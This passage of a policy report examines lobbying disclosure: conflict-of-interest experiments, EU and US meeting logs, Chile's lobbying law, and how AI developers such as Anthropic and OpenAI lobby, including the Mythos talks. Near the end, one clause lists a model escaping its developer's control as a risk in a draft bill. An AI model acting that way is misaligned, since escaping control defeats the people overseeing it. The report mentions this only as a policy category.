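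| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimate | about USD 16.50 | about USD 14 |
| High estimate, not disclosed | about USD 20 | about USD 17 |
| High estimate, disclosed | about USD 24 | about USD 18 |

People discounted the advice more when they knew about the conflict, but not enough. Advisers raised their figures by about USD 4 when their conflict was disclosed, and the estimates ended up even further from the truth. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to make up for the expected discount. Others may have felt that a warning made it fair to mislead people.

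A Member with a declared consultancy might likewise reason that everyone knows about the job, so there is no need to hold back. But the advisers in the experiment were strangers who had no reputation to protect, and they could not turn down the conflict. Later studies changed these conditions. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure did reduce bias when the people receiving the advice could punish the adviser. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to refuse it, and so gave less biased advice.

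Members can also refuse outside work, so the last experiment is the most relevant to them. If its result carried over to Parliament, fewer Members should have taken paid work once they had to publish the exact amounts, but the figures do not show this. Transparency International EU put the share with paid side jobs at 31% in 2018 and, in *Burning the candle at both ends* (2021), at 27% in October 2021. The share was about a quarter in May 2024, shortly after the new rules took effect, and close to a third that December.

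The rise during 2024 is weak evidence against deterrence, because the June election replaced many Members and some of the newcomers may not yet have given up their old jobs. Declared income fell over the same months, from EUR 8.7 million a year to EUR 6.3 million, but this may also reflect the change in membership. A better test would be to follow the same Members through the term and check whether those whose outside jobs attracted press coverage were more likely to give up those jobs.

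## What have published meeting records been used for, and have they changed decisions?

Researchers have mostly used published meeting records to show who gets access to officials, and the records are good evidence of this. They are much weaker evidence of influence, because a log cannot show what an official would have decided without the meeting. There is also little good causal evidence on whether publication itself changes who gets meetings or what officials decide, partly because there are rarely records of meetings held before publication began.

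### The Omnibus I study

The study of Omnibus I by Kergueno and colleagues is a good example of how researchers can use the EU's logs. It combines the Commission's published meetings since December 2024 with Members' meetings since July 2024, both up to 1 October 2026. It uses data retrieved on 7 October, so it leaves out meetings published after that date.

The logs show that NGOs and small businesses got small shares of the meetings. They also show whom Commissioner Dombrovskis met before he presented the proposal. Between taking office on 1 December 2024 and presenting it on 26 February 2025, he disclosed 12 meetings with interest representatives, eight of them about simplifying EU rules. Four of the 12 were with organisations based outside the EU or representing American business. That is a small number, but Parliament's records show a similar pattern. In 2025, when Warborn led Parliament's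 work on the law, he met organisations linked to American interests more often than those from any other country, including his native Sweden.

The logs were less useful for the closed roundtable, which replaced a public consultation. A list that Transparency International EU eventually obtained shows that at least two-thirds of the 110 organisations represented business and only 13 were NGOs. The logs did show that the participants, about 0.5% of registered organisations, accounted for more than one in ten of the Commission's published meetings since December 2024. Kergueno and colleagues conclude that the roundtable favoured organisations that were already well connected. This is plausible, but most of the period they counted falls after the roundtable, so some participants may have become well connected later.

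The final directive reduced the scope of both sustainability laws and deleted the duty to adopt a climate transition plan. These changes closely matched what some industry groups had asked for. ExxonMobil met Dombrovskis the day before the roundtable and later claimed that one of the laws had been "modified because of our advocacy". Few studies of meeting logs include such a statement, but companies have reasons to exaggerate their lobbying success. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had first mentioned the Omnibus in November 2024, before Dombrovskis took office. His logged meetings therefore cannot explain why the Commission decided to cut the rules, although they may have affected how far it cut them.

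The study came out eight months after the directive's adoption, too late to affect it. Earlier scrutiny had some effect on procedure. In November 2025 the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared the proposal, which led the Commission to revise its lawmaking guidelines. But according to Kergueno and colleagues, the revision sets no requirements for balance or transparency at such roundtables.

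### A few hundred organisations hold almost half of the meetings

Access to the Commission is highly concentrated. Kergueno counted 27,523 published meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, and 500 organisations accounted for 47% of them. Those 500, about 3% of the register, averaged roughly 26 meetings each, while the rest averaged less than one. Of the 100 organisations with the most meetings, 84 represented corporate interests. NGOs make up 27% of registered organisations but took part in 16% of meetings.

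Some concentration is reasonable. A trade association may speak for thousands of firms, and a carmaker that has to follow a dozen EU laws has more to discuss than a charity that works on one. Many organisations also joined the register only in 2025 and may not have asked for a meeting yet. The logs omit refused requests, so readers cannot tell from the 47% figure how much of the concentration is due to favouritism.

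### Do Members agree with the lobbyists they meet?

Logs can also help researchers study how lobbying relates to what politicians say and do. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues, 2023) compares almost 49,000 position papers from about 2,560 trade associations, trade unions and NGOs with Members' speeches and amendments from the 2014–19 term. A language model summarised each paper and speech, and rewrote each amendment as a sentence a lobbyist might have written to request it. Another program then measured how similar the texts were in meaning.

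To test the method, they checked whether the similarity scores could predict two kinds of known link between a Member and a lobby group: retweets and published meetings. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked pair. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Retweets | Published meetings |
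|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Number of position papers and amendments that each side wrote | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Similarity between position papers and amendments | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Similarity between position papers and speeches | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Similar views between lobby groups and Members predict meetings, but only somewhat better than how much each side wrote. Much of the result for meetings may therefore reflect that active lobby groups tend to meet active Members.

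Members did not have to publish meetings before 2019, so the meetings in this test come from the following term and involve only the 125 Members who won re-election. The similar views therefore came before the logged meetings. This fits the idea that lobbyists seek out politicians who already agree with them, though earlier, unpublished meetings may have helped shape those views. Suresh and colleagues do not claim to have found influence, and they avoided naming individual pairs in case a false match damaged a Member's reputation.

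Other researchers use logs to study which politicians lobbyists choose to meet. *Seeking friends and influencers* (Alemán and Dockendorff, 2024) uses eight years of legally required records to study this for business and labour groups in Chile's Congress. Many earlier studies of this question in the United States relied on surveys of lobbyists, which often had few respondents. Utrecht University's *Lobbying in Europe* offers a free dataset of European Parliament Members' published meetings since 2019.

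### American regulators and the Volcker Rule

Legislators often leave the details of a law to regulators, so lobbyists try to influence regulators too. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act that the United States passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, limits banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds. Congress left many of the rule's definitions to federal agencies. Soon after the law passed, five of these agencies began to publish records of their meetings about it.

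*Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"* (Krawiec, 2013) used these logs to count who met with the agencies before they proposed a detailed rule in October 2011.

| Who met the agencies | Meetings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Banks and other financial institutions | 351 | 78% |
| Law firms representing the financial industry | 35 | 8% |
| Financial trade associations, lobbyists and policy advisers | 33 | 7% |
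| Public interest, labour, research and advocacy groups | 19 | 4% |
| The rule's two Senate sponsors, Paul Volcker (who devised it) and their staff | 12 | 3% |

The financial industry accounted for 93.1% of the meetings. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, almost as many as the 31 held by all the groups and people who might have argued against the banks.

Krawiec counted a joint meeting once for each organisation that attended, so these figures overstate the number of separate meetings. One meeting between a trade association and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had 27 listed representatives of financial institutions. If each came from a different institution, that meeting added 27 to the industry's total. The method also inflates the other side's figures, since four trade unions that attended one SEC meeting together counted as four meetings.

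Other counts also show a large imbalance. Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013) ranked organisations by number of meetings with three of the agencies, and 18 of the top 20 were financial institutions, their lawyers or their trade association. The Nation's *The Volcker Rule* counted at least 111 meetings with Wall Street groups over three years and 18 with groups that wanted a strict rule.

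Krawiec found from the logs and from written comments that hedge funds wanted the limits on banks' trading to be narrow, even though banks compete with them. The funds mostly worried about losing banks' investments. Regulators therefore heard less disagreement within the industry than press reports had suggested they would.

Reformers were heavily outnumbered in the meetings, but The Nation, a left-leaning magazine, judged that they had "made a real difference" to the final rule. Krawiec did not try to measure influence, and counting meetings treats them all as equally important, even though a senator who wrote the law probably has more influence on a regulator than a regional bank does.

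### Meetings at the White House's regulatory review office

In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules before agencies can issue them. In the 1980s, critics complained that companies used secret meetings there to weaken rules. In response, President Clinton ordered the office in 1993 to log its meetings with outsiders about rules under review.

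Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, used these logs to test whether lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. They examined 1,526 final rules the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Outside groups lobbied on only 126 of them during the review. For these rules, Haeder and Yackee used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft the agency sent for review with the version it later published.

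Interest groups choose which rules to lobby on, and those rules may differ from the rest. The study therefore first modelled which rules attracted lobbying, and then took this into account when estimating how much their text changed. The main results were as follows:

- The median rule in the analysis changed by 11%.
- For each additional interest group that lobbied, the text changed by a further 0.6 percentage points.
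- For each additional meeting that only industry groups attended, it changed by a further 2.3 percentage points.
- For meetings that only public interest groups attended, the estimate was about 5 points, but its margin of error was so wide that the true effect could be zero.

Haeder and Yackee's estimate of influence is larger for public interest groups than for industry, but much less certain, perhaps because few meetings involved only public interest groups. This does not quite support their conclusion that public interest groups do not appear to have the same influence as industry.

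The measure also counts any change in the text, whether or not a lobbyist had asked for it. Individual cases can show whether a change matched a request. Drug industry groups lobbied the office about a Food and Drug Administration rule, and one of them asked in writing for a delay for a widely used asthma drug. The final rule gave that drug another year. Haeder and Yackee treat this as suggestive, and say their overall result is an association that may not be causal. The office might, for instance, have changed the most controversial rules even without the lobbying.

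Such logs can be short enough to read in full. The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking* (2020) reports nearly 800 meetings on 315 proposed rules over the same six and a half years, with no more than 17 meetings on any one rule.

### White House visits and share prices

Brown and Huang, in *All the President's Friends*, used the White House's visitor logs to ask what access is worth to a company. They found 2,401 meetings at the White House between executives of large American companies and federal officials from 2009 to 2015. They measured each company's "abnormal return", how much its share price rose or fell beyond what one would expect from the market as a whole.

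The average abnormal return was 0.38% from one day before a meeting to ten days after it, or USD 38 million for a company worth USD 10 billion. It was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Barack Obama's presidential campaign than to his opponent's, and 0.27% for the others. Companies that had sent executives to the White House also later received more government contracts and more favourable regulatory decisions than similar companies that had not.

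This could be because companies visit when they already expect good news, such as a contract that is nearly ready to sign. The 2016 election provides a better test, because few people expected Donald Trump to win. In the three days after the result, shares in companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.7% worse than those of similar companies. Investors evidently valued this access, although Trump's victory may have changed these companies' prospects in other ways. *Inside the revolving door*, a study of Argentina, finds that companies and people with more logged lobbying meetings tend to win more public contracts, but this is only a correlation.

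Companies' share prices also rose when the White House released logs of their visits, especially visits that the media had not yet reported. Investors seem to have treated a newly revealed visit as good news for the company, and apparently did not expect it to lose access because of the publicity.

### Has publication changed who gets access?

To test this properly, researchers would need to know who met officials before anyone had to publish meetings. A building's security records could help, because guards usually register visitors whether or not the public can see the list. Researchers could also make a comparison if a government stopped publishing its log but still let them see it. The White House stopped publishing its log in April 2017, citing national security and privacy, but it closed the records completely. Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*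 notes that this made a thorough study of visits under the new president impossible.

The available clues suggest that publication alone does little to make access more equal. While American regulators were still writing rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the Los Angeles Times' *Financial reform law offers look at lobbyists’ efforts to shape it* reported that the new meeting logs had attracted little public notice and did not appear to have affected the rulemaking. Elisse Walter, a member of the SEC, told the newspaper that recent meetings were "like the meetings we have always had".

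The White House's review office had logged its meetings for over a decade before the period that Haeder and Yackee studied, yet industry still dominated them. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, used the same logs in *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* and found that 65% of participants represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups.

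European figures are similar. Kergueno found that the NGO share of Commission meetings had stayed at 16% since December 2024, when the Commission extended its publication duty to many more officials. An analysis by the news outlet Table.Media, cited by The Good Lobby (2026), found that the NGO share of meetings with commissioners' private offices fell from 22% in the previous term to 16% in 2025. The Commission's priorities had meanwhile moved from climate policy towards competitiveness, which probably affected the share far more than publishing the meetings did.

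Publication may still have had an effect. Access might have been even more unequal without it, and publicity may have discouraged a few especially embarrassing meetings, which would hardly change the percentages.

The closest thing to a causal test is an experiment on political donations rather than meetings. Gulzar, Ladino and Riaño (2025) tested in Colombia whether information could stop newly elected mayors from favouring their campaign donors when awarding public contracts. Some mayors received information about the relevant rules, and some of the bodies that oversee them received help with monitoring. This deterred favouritism cost-effectively only when both the mayors and their legal overseers received usable information identifying the donors and their recent contracts. If meeting logs work the same way, publishing a large database will achieve little unless someone with power over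 the officials uses it and the officials know that it is being used.

### Chile's lobbying law

Chile has gone further than most countries in publishing records of officials' contacts with lobbyists. Its 2014 lobbying law covers ministers, legislators, municipal officials and the armed forces, among others. Someone who wants to lobby one of them must request a meeting online. In most of the executive branch, the official has three working days to accept the request, refuse it or pass it on, and must update the public register every month.

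Chile's register must state who attended each meeting, whom they represented, whether they were paid to do so, and what they discussed. Officials must also publish their work trips, including the cost and who paid, and any official or courtesy gifts they receive. Between November 2014 and October 2023 they published about 673,000 meetings, 690,000 trips and 55,000 gifts, according to the OECD's review *The Regulation of Lobbying and Influence in Chile*. Many of these entries have nothing to do with lobbying, and municipal representatives told the OECD that the records of technical trips and protocol gifts were not very useful.

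The law also requires an official who accepts a meeting on a particular matter to accept requests from everyone else who asks for a meeting on it, as the OECD explains. The EU's publication rules include no such duty. If a mining company gets a meeting about a draft rule on water use, for example, a farmers' group could find it in the register and demand one too. This is a promising way to help people use published records to gain access to officials. But the register does not include refused requests, so outsiders cannot easily check whether officials obey.

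Cornell Policy Review's *Lobby Law in Chile*, an early assessment, describes a trend towards more formal contacts with officials, but says that implementation was uneven and depended heavily on officials' political will. According to the OECD, enforcement is also weak because the penalties apply only to officials and do not deter them.

The public does not seem reassured. In a 2023 survey, 83.7% of Chileans said that a few powerful groups governed the country in their own interest, compared with an average of 72.1% across Latin America. This is weak evidence about the law's effects, because Chile also had mass protests in 2019 and two failed attempts to replace its constitution, and a register that reveals more lobbying could increase distrust even if it improved officials' conduct. It would be more useful to know whether smaller organisations got more meetings after 2014, but Chile has no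 earlier register to compare with. Researchers could instead test whether groups that cited the equal-treatment duty were more likely to get a meeting than similar groups that did not.

### Could publicity make decisions worse?

The political scientist David Stasavage has argued that negotiators posture when the public can watch them. They want to look loyal to the people they represent, so they may take a harder line than they privately think is wise and ignore information that points towards a compromise.

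The argument is a good one, but it applies more to open negotiations than to meeting logs. A log entry that names a company and a draft law does not reveal what anyone said, so the Member can still be frank. The Commission's published minutes are more likely to discourage frankness, because they summarise the arguments. Logs may encourage another kind of posturing, however. A Member who knows that reporters count meetings could add a few short ones with charities to make the log look more balanced, then ignore what the charities say.

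Publishing meeting records may also push lobbying into channels that nobody records. Chile's register leaves out emails and WhatsApp messages, and the OECD believes that an important part of lobbying there remains hidden. The law may not have caused this, since officials and lobbyists presumably messaged each other before 2014 too. Walter's remark about American regulators is slight evidence against such a shift, because it suggests that the new logs had not disrupted ordinary meetings. One remedy is to cover more channels, as the 1993 White House order did by requiring the review office to make outsiders' written communications public too.

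Publicity might also deter small organisations from meeting policymakers. Registration is one burden, although Members of the European Parliament can meet unregistered groups. A group that depends on government grants may not want officials to see that it has been meeting their critics. There is little evidence on how often small organisations are deterred. The NGO share of the Commission's meetings has held steady under the wider rules, which suggests that the rules have not driven away large numbers of NGOs, but the smallest groups could have dropped out without much effect on that share.

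Finally, logs may also help lobbyists. Suresh and colleagues warn that their results could show lobby groups which political groups to target, and large companies can afford to pay someone to read the logs every day. A small charity may gain more from a public log, though, because it has few other ways to find out whom its rivals are meeting. Large companies often know already, because they employ consultants and former officials who hear about it.

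## How do AI developers meet policymakers now, and how much is on record?

AI developers talk to legislators and regulators in every large jurisdiction, but what the public can learn about these contacts depends on where they happen. The EU publishes records of individual meetings, while the United States mostly publishes how much companies spend on lobbying and which subjects they raise, not whom they met or when.

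| Place | Who files | Individual meetings named? | How soon | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, including the AI Office | Commissioners, their private offices and senior officials | Yes | Within two weeks | Organisation, date, subject and minutes |
| European Parliament | Members | Yes | No fixed deadline | Organisation, date and a subject, often vague |
| US Congress | Companies and lobbying firms | No | 20 days after each quarter | Spending, subjects, bills, bodies contacted and lobbyists' names |
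| US federal agencies | Companies and lobbying firms; a few offices keep their own logs | Rarely | As for Congress | As for Congress |
| UK government | Departments, for ministers and the most senior officials | Yes | Quarterly, often months after the meeting | Organisation and a short purpose |
| California | Companies, lobbying firms and lobbyists | No | A month after each quarter | Spending, and the bills and agency decisions lobbied on |

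American gift rules are stricter than the European Parliament's, which permit the AI developer to pay for the EUR 80 dinner. Members of Congress normally could not have accepted it, because they may not take meals from registered lobbyists or the companies that employ them, with some exceptions for events. In California, a registered lobbyist may spend no more than USD 10 a month on gifts to any one official. But neither Congress nor the California legislature would have had to publish that the conversation took place, whereas the European Parliament requires an entry for the meeting.

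### Brussels

In principle, the Commission has the most detailed record because its rule requires minutes. The rule covered only about 400 top officials until the Commission widened it, according to Euronews. It should now cover the director of the AI Office, Lucilla Sioli, and probably the managers below her. It is unlikely to cover the technical staff who read developers' safety documents, and its exemption for information officials request could exclude many of the remaining contacts.

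Developers also meet the Commission in groups. Before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, a package to loosen parts of the AI Act and of data protection law, it held five workshops to hear how the existing rules worked in practice. It called them "reality checks". LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) counts 138 participants, including 114 companies and nine civil society organisations. LobbyControl campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many companies would be expected to attend because they have to apply these rules. Still, companies outnumbered civil society organisations by about thirteen to one. If the Commission treats the workshops as requests for expertise, as it did with the Omnibus I roundtable, they need not appear in its log.

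In Parliament, a Member who meets an AI developer by appointment must publish the meeting under the ordinary rules, and the published records have the usual gaps. Deirdre Clune's 21 meetings on the AI Act, for example, were missing from her log until a newspaper asked about them. The logs can still give a rough idea of which companies lobby most. In the first half of 2025, large technology companies held an average of three lobbying meetings a day in Brussels, and AI was the subject they lobbied on most, according to campaigners' figures in MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). Amazon met Commission officials most often, and Meta had the most meetings with Members.

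These totals cover much more than AI. Amazon also runs retail and delivery businesses, so a meeting with it may be about parcel delivery. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do little besides AI, so readers can infer more about a meeting's subject from the company's name, but they would still have to find every entry, including any with a misspelled name.

### Washington

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists report every quarter to both chambers of Congress. Each report lists the total spent, general issue codes, the specific subjects, the lobbyists' names and the public bodies they contacted. It does not name the officials or give the dates and number of meetings.

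The descriptions in federal filings vary a lot in usefulness. One filing for Anthropic uses the issue code "Computer Industry" and refers to AI "Reliability, Infrastructure" and national security, which could cover almost anything the company does. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 was more informative. The subjects included military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy", according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic was then in a dispute with the Pentagon about how the military could use its models, so a reader who followed the news could work out what the company wanted to discuss. The report would not show how many legislators the company had raised the matter with.

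Anthropic's second-quarter lobbying filings named both chambers of Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline and led to hurried negotiations. These negotiations must have been among the most important contacts any AI developer had with the US government that year. The filings show only that Anthropic lobbied the Commerce Department at some point between April and June, and that export controls were among the subjects of its lobbying.

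The list of named lobbyists is also incomplete. Employees count as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for the company over three months. A chief executive who travels to meet six senators would normally fall below this threshold, although the company must still include the cost in its lobbying total. This is a large gap because senior politicians are most likely to meet chief executives.

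The American system covers consultancies better than the EU's does. A lobbying firm must register separately for each client, as Fierce Government Relations did for Anthropic, and report each quarter on its work for that client. Readers therefore do not have to wait until the end of a financial year, as they do in the EU, though the American reports do not list meetings either.

US federal agencies have no general duty to publish their meetings with companies, but some do so for particular rules. Financial regulators logged their meetings on the Volcker Rule, and the White House's regulatory review office logs meetings about the rules it reviews. An AI developer that meets with that office about a rule will appear in its log, but one that discusses safety tests with the Commerce Department may not appear in any public record.

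### London and Sacramento

Every quarter, British government departments publish a list of the meetings that ministers and the most senior civil servants held with outside organisations. Each entry lists the organisation and the purpose of the meeting, often in a phrase such as "to discuss AI". Departments usually publish the list some time after the quarter ends, so a meeting in January may become public only in the summer. Backbench members of Parliament, who hold no government post, do not have to publish their meetings in this way.

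The UK also has a public register of lobbyists, but it covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the top officials for clients. Companies' own lobbyists do not have to register, and nobody has to declare a lobbying budget, so the UK has no equivalent of the American spending figures. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests developers' models, is part of a department whose returns cover only its ministers and most senior staff, so most of the institute's exchanges with developers do not appear.

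A case from 2025 illustrates how much a British entry can leave out. In August, the Guardian reported that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed giving everyone in the UK access to the paid version of ChatGPT. The idea could have cost up to GBP 2 billion, and people close to the talks said Kyle never took it seriously. The government's returns had already disclosed that the two men dined together that spring, but the newspaper learned of the proposal from unnamed sources.

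Like the federal reports, California's give quarterly totals and don't list meetings. They are useful mainly because companies must list the bills they lobbied on. Committee staff also publish an analysis of each bill that names the organisations for and against it.

Letters to Californian legislators often become public too, and can be far more informative than a log of meetings. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the legislature proposing detailed changes to SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The letter was public within days, and supporters of the bill could compare it with the amendments that legislators adopted in August. OpenAI's letter opposing the bill also became public before the final votes. A record of meetings about SB 1047 would have added little to what the public knew of either company's position, though it would have shown which legislators each company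 met.

### What the companies spend

In the United States, Anthropic and OpenAI still spend much less on lobbying than the largest technology companies, but their spending is growing fast. The figures below cover federal lobbying in 2026 and come from Axios and Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

| Company | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
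| Meta | USD 7.1 million | USD 5.99 million |
| Google | USD 2.9 million | USD 3.57 million |
| Anthropic | USD 1.6 million | USD 1.97 million |
| OpenAI | USD 1 million | USD 1.2 million |

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent USD 360,000 on lobbying and OpenAI spent USD 560,000. Anthropic spent USD 3.1 million in all of 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026.

Meta spent USD 5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to about USD 19 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about USD 7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter.

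That last figure is not comparable with those in the table. An increase of 23% to USD 7.5 million implies about USD 6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own totals for that quarter, as reported by Issue One, add up to USD 4.4 million. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, may have added the income that outside lobbying firms reported. This would count some money twice, since a company's own report should already include the fees it pays such firms. Sources also differ on Google, with Issue One giving USD 5.3 million for its parent company, Alphabet, in the second quarter and Axios giving USD 3.57 million for Google. The direction is clear on any method, but comparisons between companies are reliable only within one source.

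More than 3,500 US federal lobbyists, a quarter of the total, worked on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group, whose figures appear in TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026). That was 170% more than three years earlier. Many of them presumably worked for hospitals, banks, film studios and other organisations that use AI or worry about it.

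In the EU's Transparency Register, Meta declared an annual lobbying budget of more than EUR 10 million as of May 2026, Amazon EUR 9 million, Apple EUR 8 million and Microsoft EUR 7 million, according to LobbyControl. The 23 technology companies and associations with the largest budgets declared a combined EUR 73 million, 58% more than in 2020. TechCentral.ie reports EUR 151 million for the whole industry in 2025.

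OpenAI and Anthropic should have entries too, because Commission officials covered by the rule may meet only registered organisations. Neither is among the technology companies that LobbyControl highlights for the largest increases. Any figure they declare would be less current than their American ones, since the register collects yearly amounts and the US reports are quarterly. It might also be less reliable. LobbyControl thinks the register has too few staff to check its data, suspects that some large companies declare too little, and found at least 16 declared budgets of EUR 1 million or more that seemed implausibly high.

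Spending totals are a poor substitute for a list of meetings. A company can spend a million dollars on junior lobbyists who meet nobody important, while an hour-long meeting between its chief executive and a commissioner costs almost nothing.

### The Mythos talks

In the spring of 2026 the Commission held talks with Anthropic about Mythos, an AI model that can find flaws in computer code. Some officials and security experts feared that attackers would use it. The talks are a good test of the Commission's log because they took place under the widened publication rule and outsiders know from press coverage that they happened.

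EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April, according to an AFP report cited in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it was discussing several models with the company, including those for cybersecurity. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, referred to the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic had promised to follow and which requires companies to assess and reduce risks (Reuters, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*, 2026). On 11 May Regnier told journalists that there had been "four or five" meetings (Landauro, *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*).

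These public statements are too vague to show how many of the four or five meetings appear in the Commission's published records, which officials they are listed under or how the entries describe them. Regnier gave a rough number without dates or names. Anyone can search the log for Anthropic, but counting the entries would not show how many of these meetings were published. Three officials who attended one meeting might each publish it, and a meeting might be missing because only junior staff attended or because it fell under the exemption for requested information. Anthropic may also have met the Commission about something else in the same weeks.

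There is some record of at least one high-level meeting. In *Meeting Director-General Vioala and Anthropic* (Vranken), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory asks the Commission for documents on a meeting between Anthropic and Roberto Viola, who heads the department that contains the AI Office. The group wants the minutes, the briefing notes, anything the two sides exchanged and all related correspondence. It is unclear whether Regnier's count included this meeting. The request shows how outsiders can use one known meeting to ask for more information, though this takes time. EU law gives the Commission 15 working days to answer, and it can extend the deadline.

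Good minutes would have been particularly useful because the public accounts of what the two sides discussed are hard to reconcile. On 11 May Regnier said that the two sides had not yet discussed possible access to Anthropic's models. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that the EU was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, and that Sioli had confirmed talks that had not led to access. By 1 June the Commission was describing several productive meetings about possible future access, according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026). Perhaps the talks moved on in those three weeks. Dated minutes could show when access first came up and who raised it.

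Journalists learned about other contacts from unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported on 28 May that Commission officials were due to visit Anthropic in San Francisco that day. Four days later, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that Anthropic had told the Commission over the weekend that it would give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A message like that might never appear in a meeting log, even though it settled the issue the meetings were about.

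In the same month, George Osborne, a former British finance minister who led the discussions for OpenAI, wrote to the Commission to offer access to a new model with similar abilities. He said OpenAI had also started contacting national governments. The Commission publicly welcomed the offer. The log did not have to include the letter, which was not a meeting either, but both sides had reasons to want it known. Anthropic had less to gain from publicity while it was withholding access.

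In early May, Anthropic turned down an invitation to discuss Mythos with Members of Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because it came at short notice. One of the company's representatives later answered Members' questions. IAPP's *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* reports that he welcomed the company's "constructive conversations" with the AI Office, the Commission and ENISA. The log of Members' meetings would not normally include a declined invitation.

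It is also debatable whether the Mythos talks were lobbying. The Commission was asking Anthropic about the risks of its product, which looks like supervision. But the AI Office had to rely on persuasion until its enforcement powers started on 2 August, and Anthropic could use the same talks to argue about how the rules should apply to it. There may be good security reasons to keep parts of such talks confidential, but they hardly apply to when the talks took place.

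### OpenAI's proposals on the AI Act

In June 2022 OpenAI staff met Commission officials to discuss the draft AI Act. That September the company sent EU officials several pages of comments on the draft. The public learned about both in June 2023, when Time magazine published documents obtained from the Commission through freedom of information requests.

OpenAI's main concern was the category of "high-risk" systems, which would have to meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Some legislators wanted this category to include general-purpose models. OpenAI argued that a model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers might use it for high-risk purposes, and that the requirements should apply mainly to those uses. It also opposed an amendment that could have made systems high-risk if they produced text or images that people might mistake for human work. In its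 view, the Act's separate duty to tell people they were dealing with AI would be enough.

The story drew attention because Altman had spent the previous weeks touring the world and calling for AI regulation. OpenAI said it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, to describe how it released its models safely and to comment on the draft based on that experience. It added that the Act had changed substantially since then and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI.

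This explanation is reasonable, and a company can want regulation in general while objecting to one category in a draft. But it also exposes a problem with the Commission's present rules, which exempt requested information from the log. If officials had asked for the company's expertise, a similar contact today could go unlogged, and the company's most specific lobbying document on the Act would be the least likely to leave a public trace.

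Time's report also came late, six days after the Parliament had adopted its position on the Act. That position did not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, though it placed separate duties on their developers. Critics could still try to influence the negotiations with the Council, which lasted until December, but they had missed the nine months after OpenAI sent its paper, when Members were writing the position. This does not show that OpenAI caused the outcome. Google and Microsoft had made similar arguments, and a legislator could have reached the same view without hearing from any of them.

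A log entry in 2022 would have shown rivals only that OpenAI was discussing the AI Act, which they could probably have guessed. They needed the paper itself to answer the company's argument about high-risk systems.

### The bill that Anthropic drafted

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of an AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of the US Congress. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) notes that Politico cited three people who knew about the company's efforts.

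The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than USD 1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to issue the order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would check the companies and their models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

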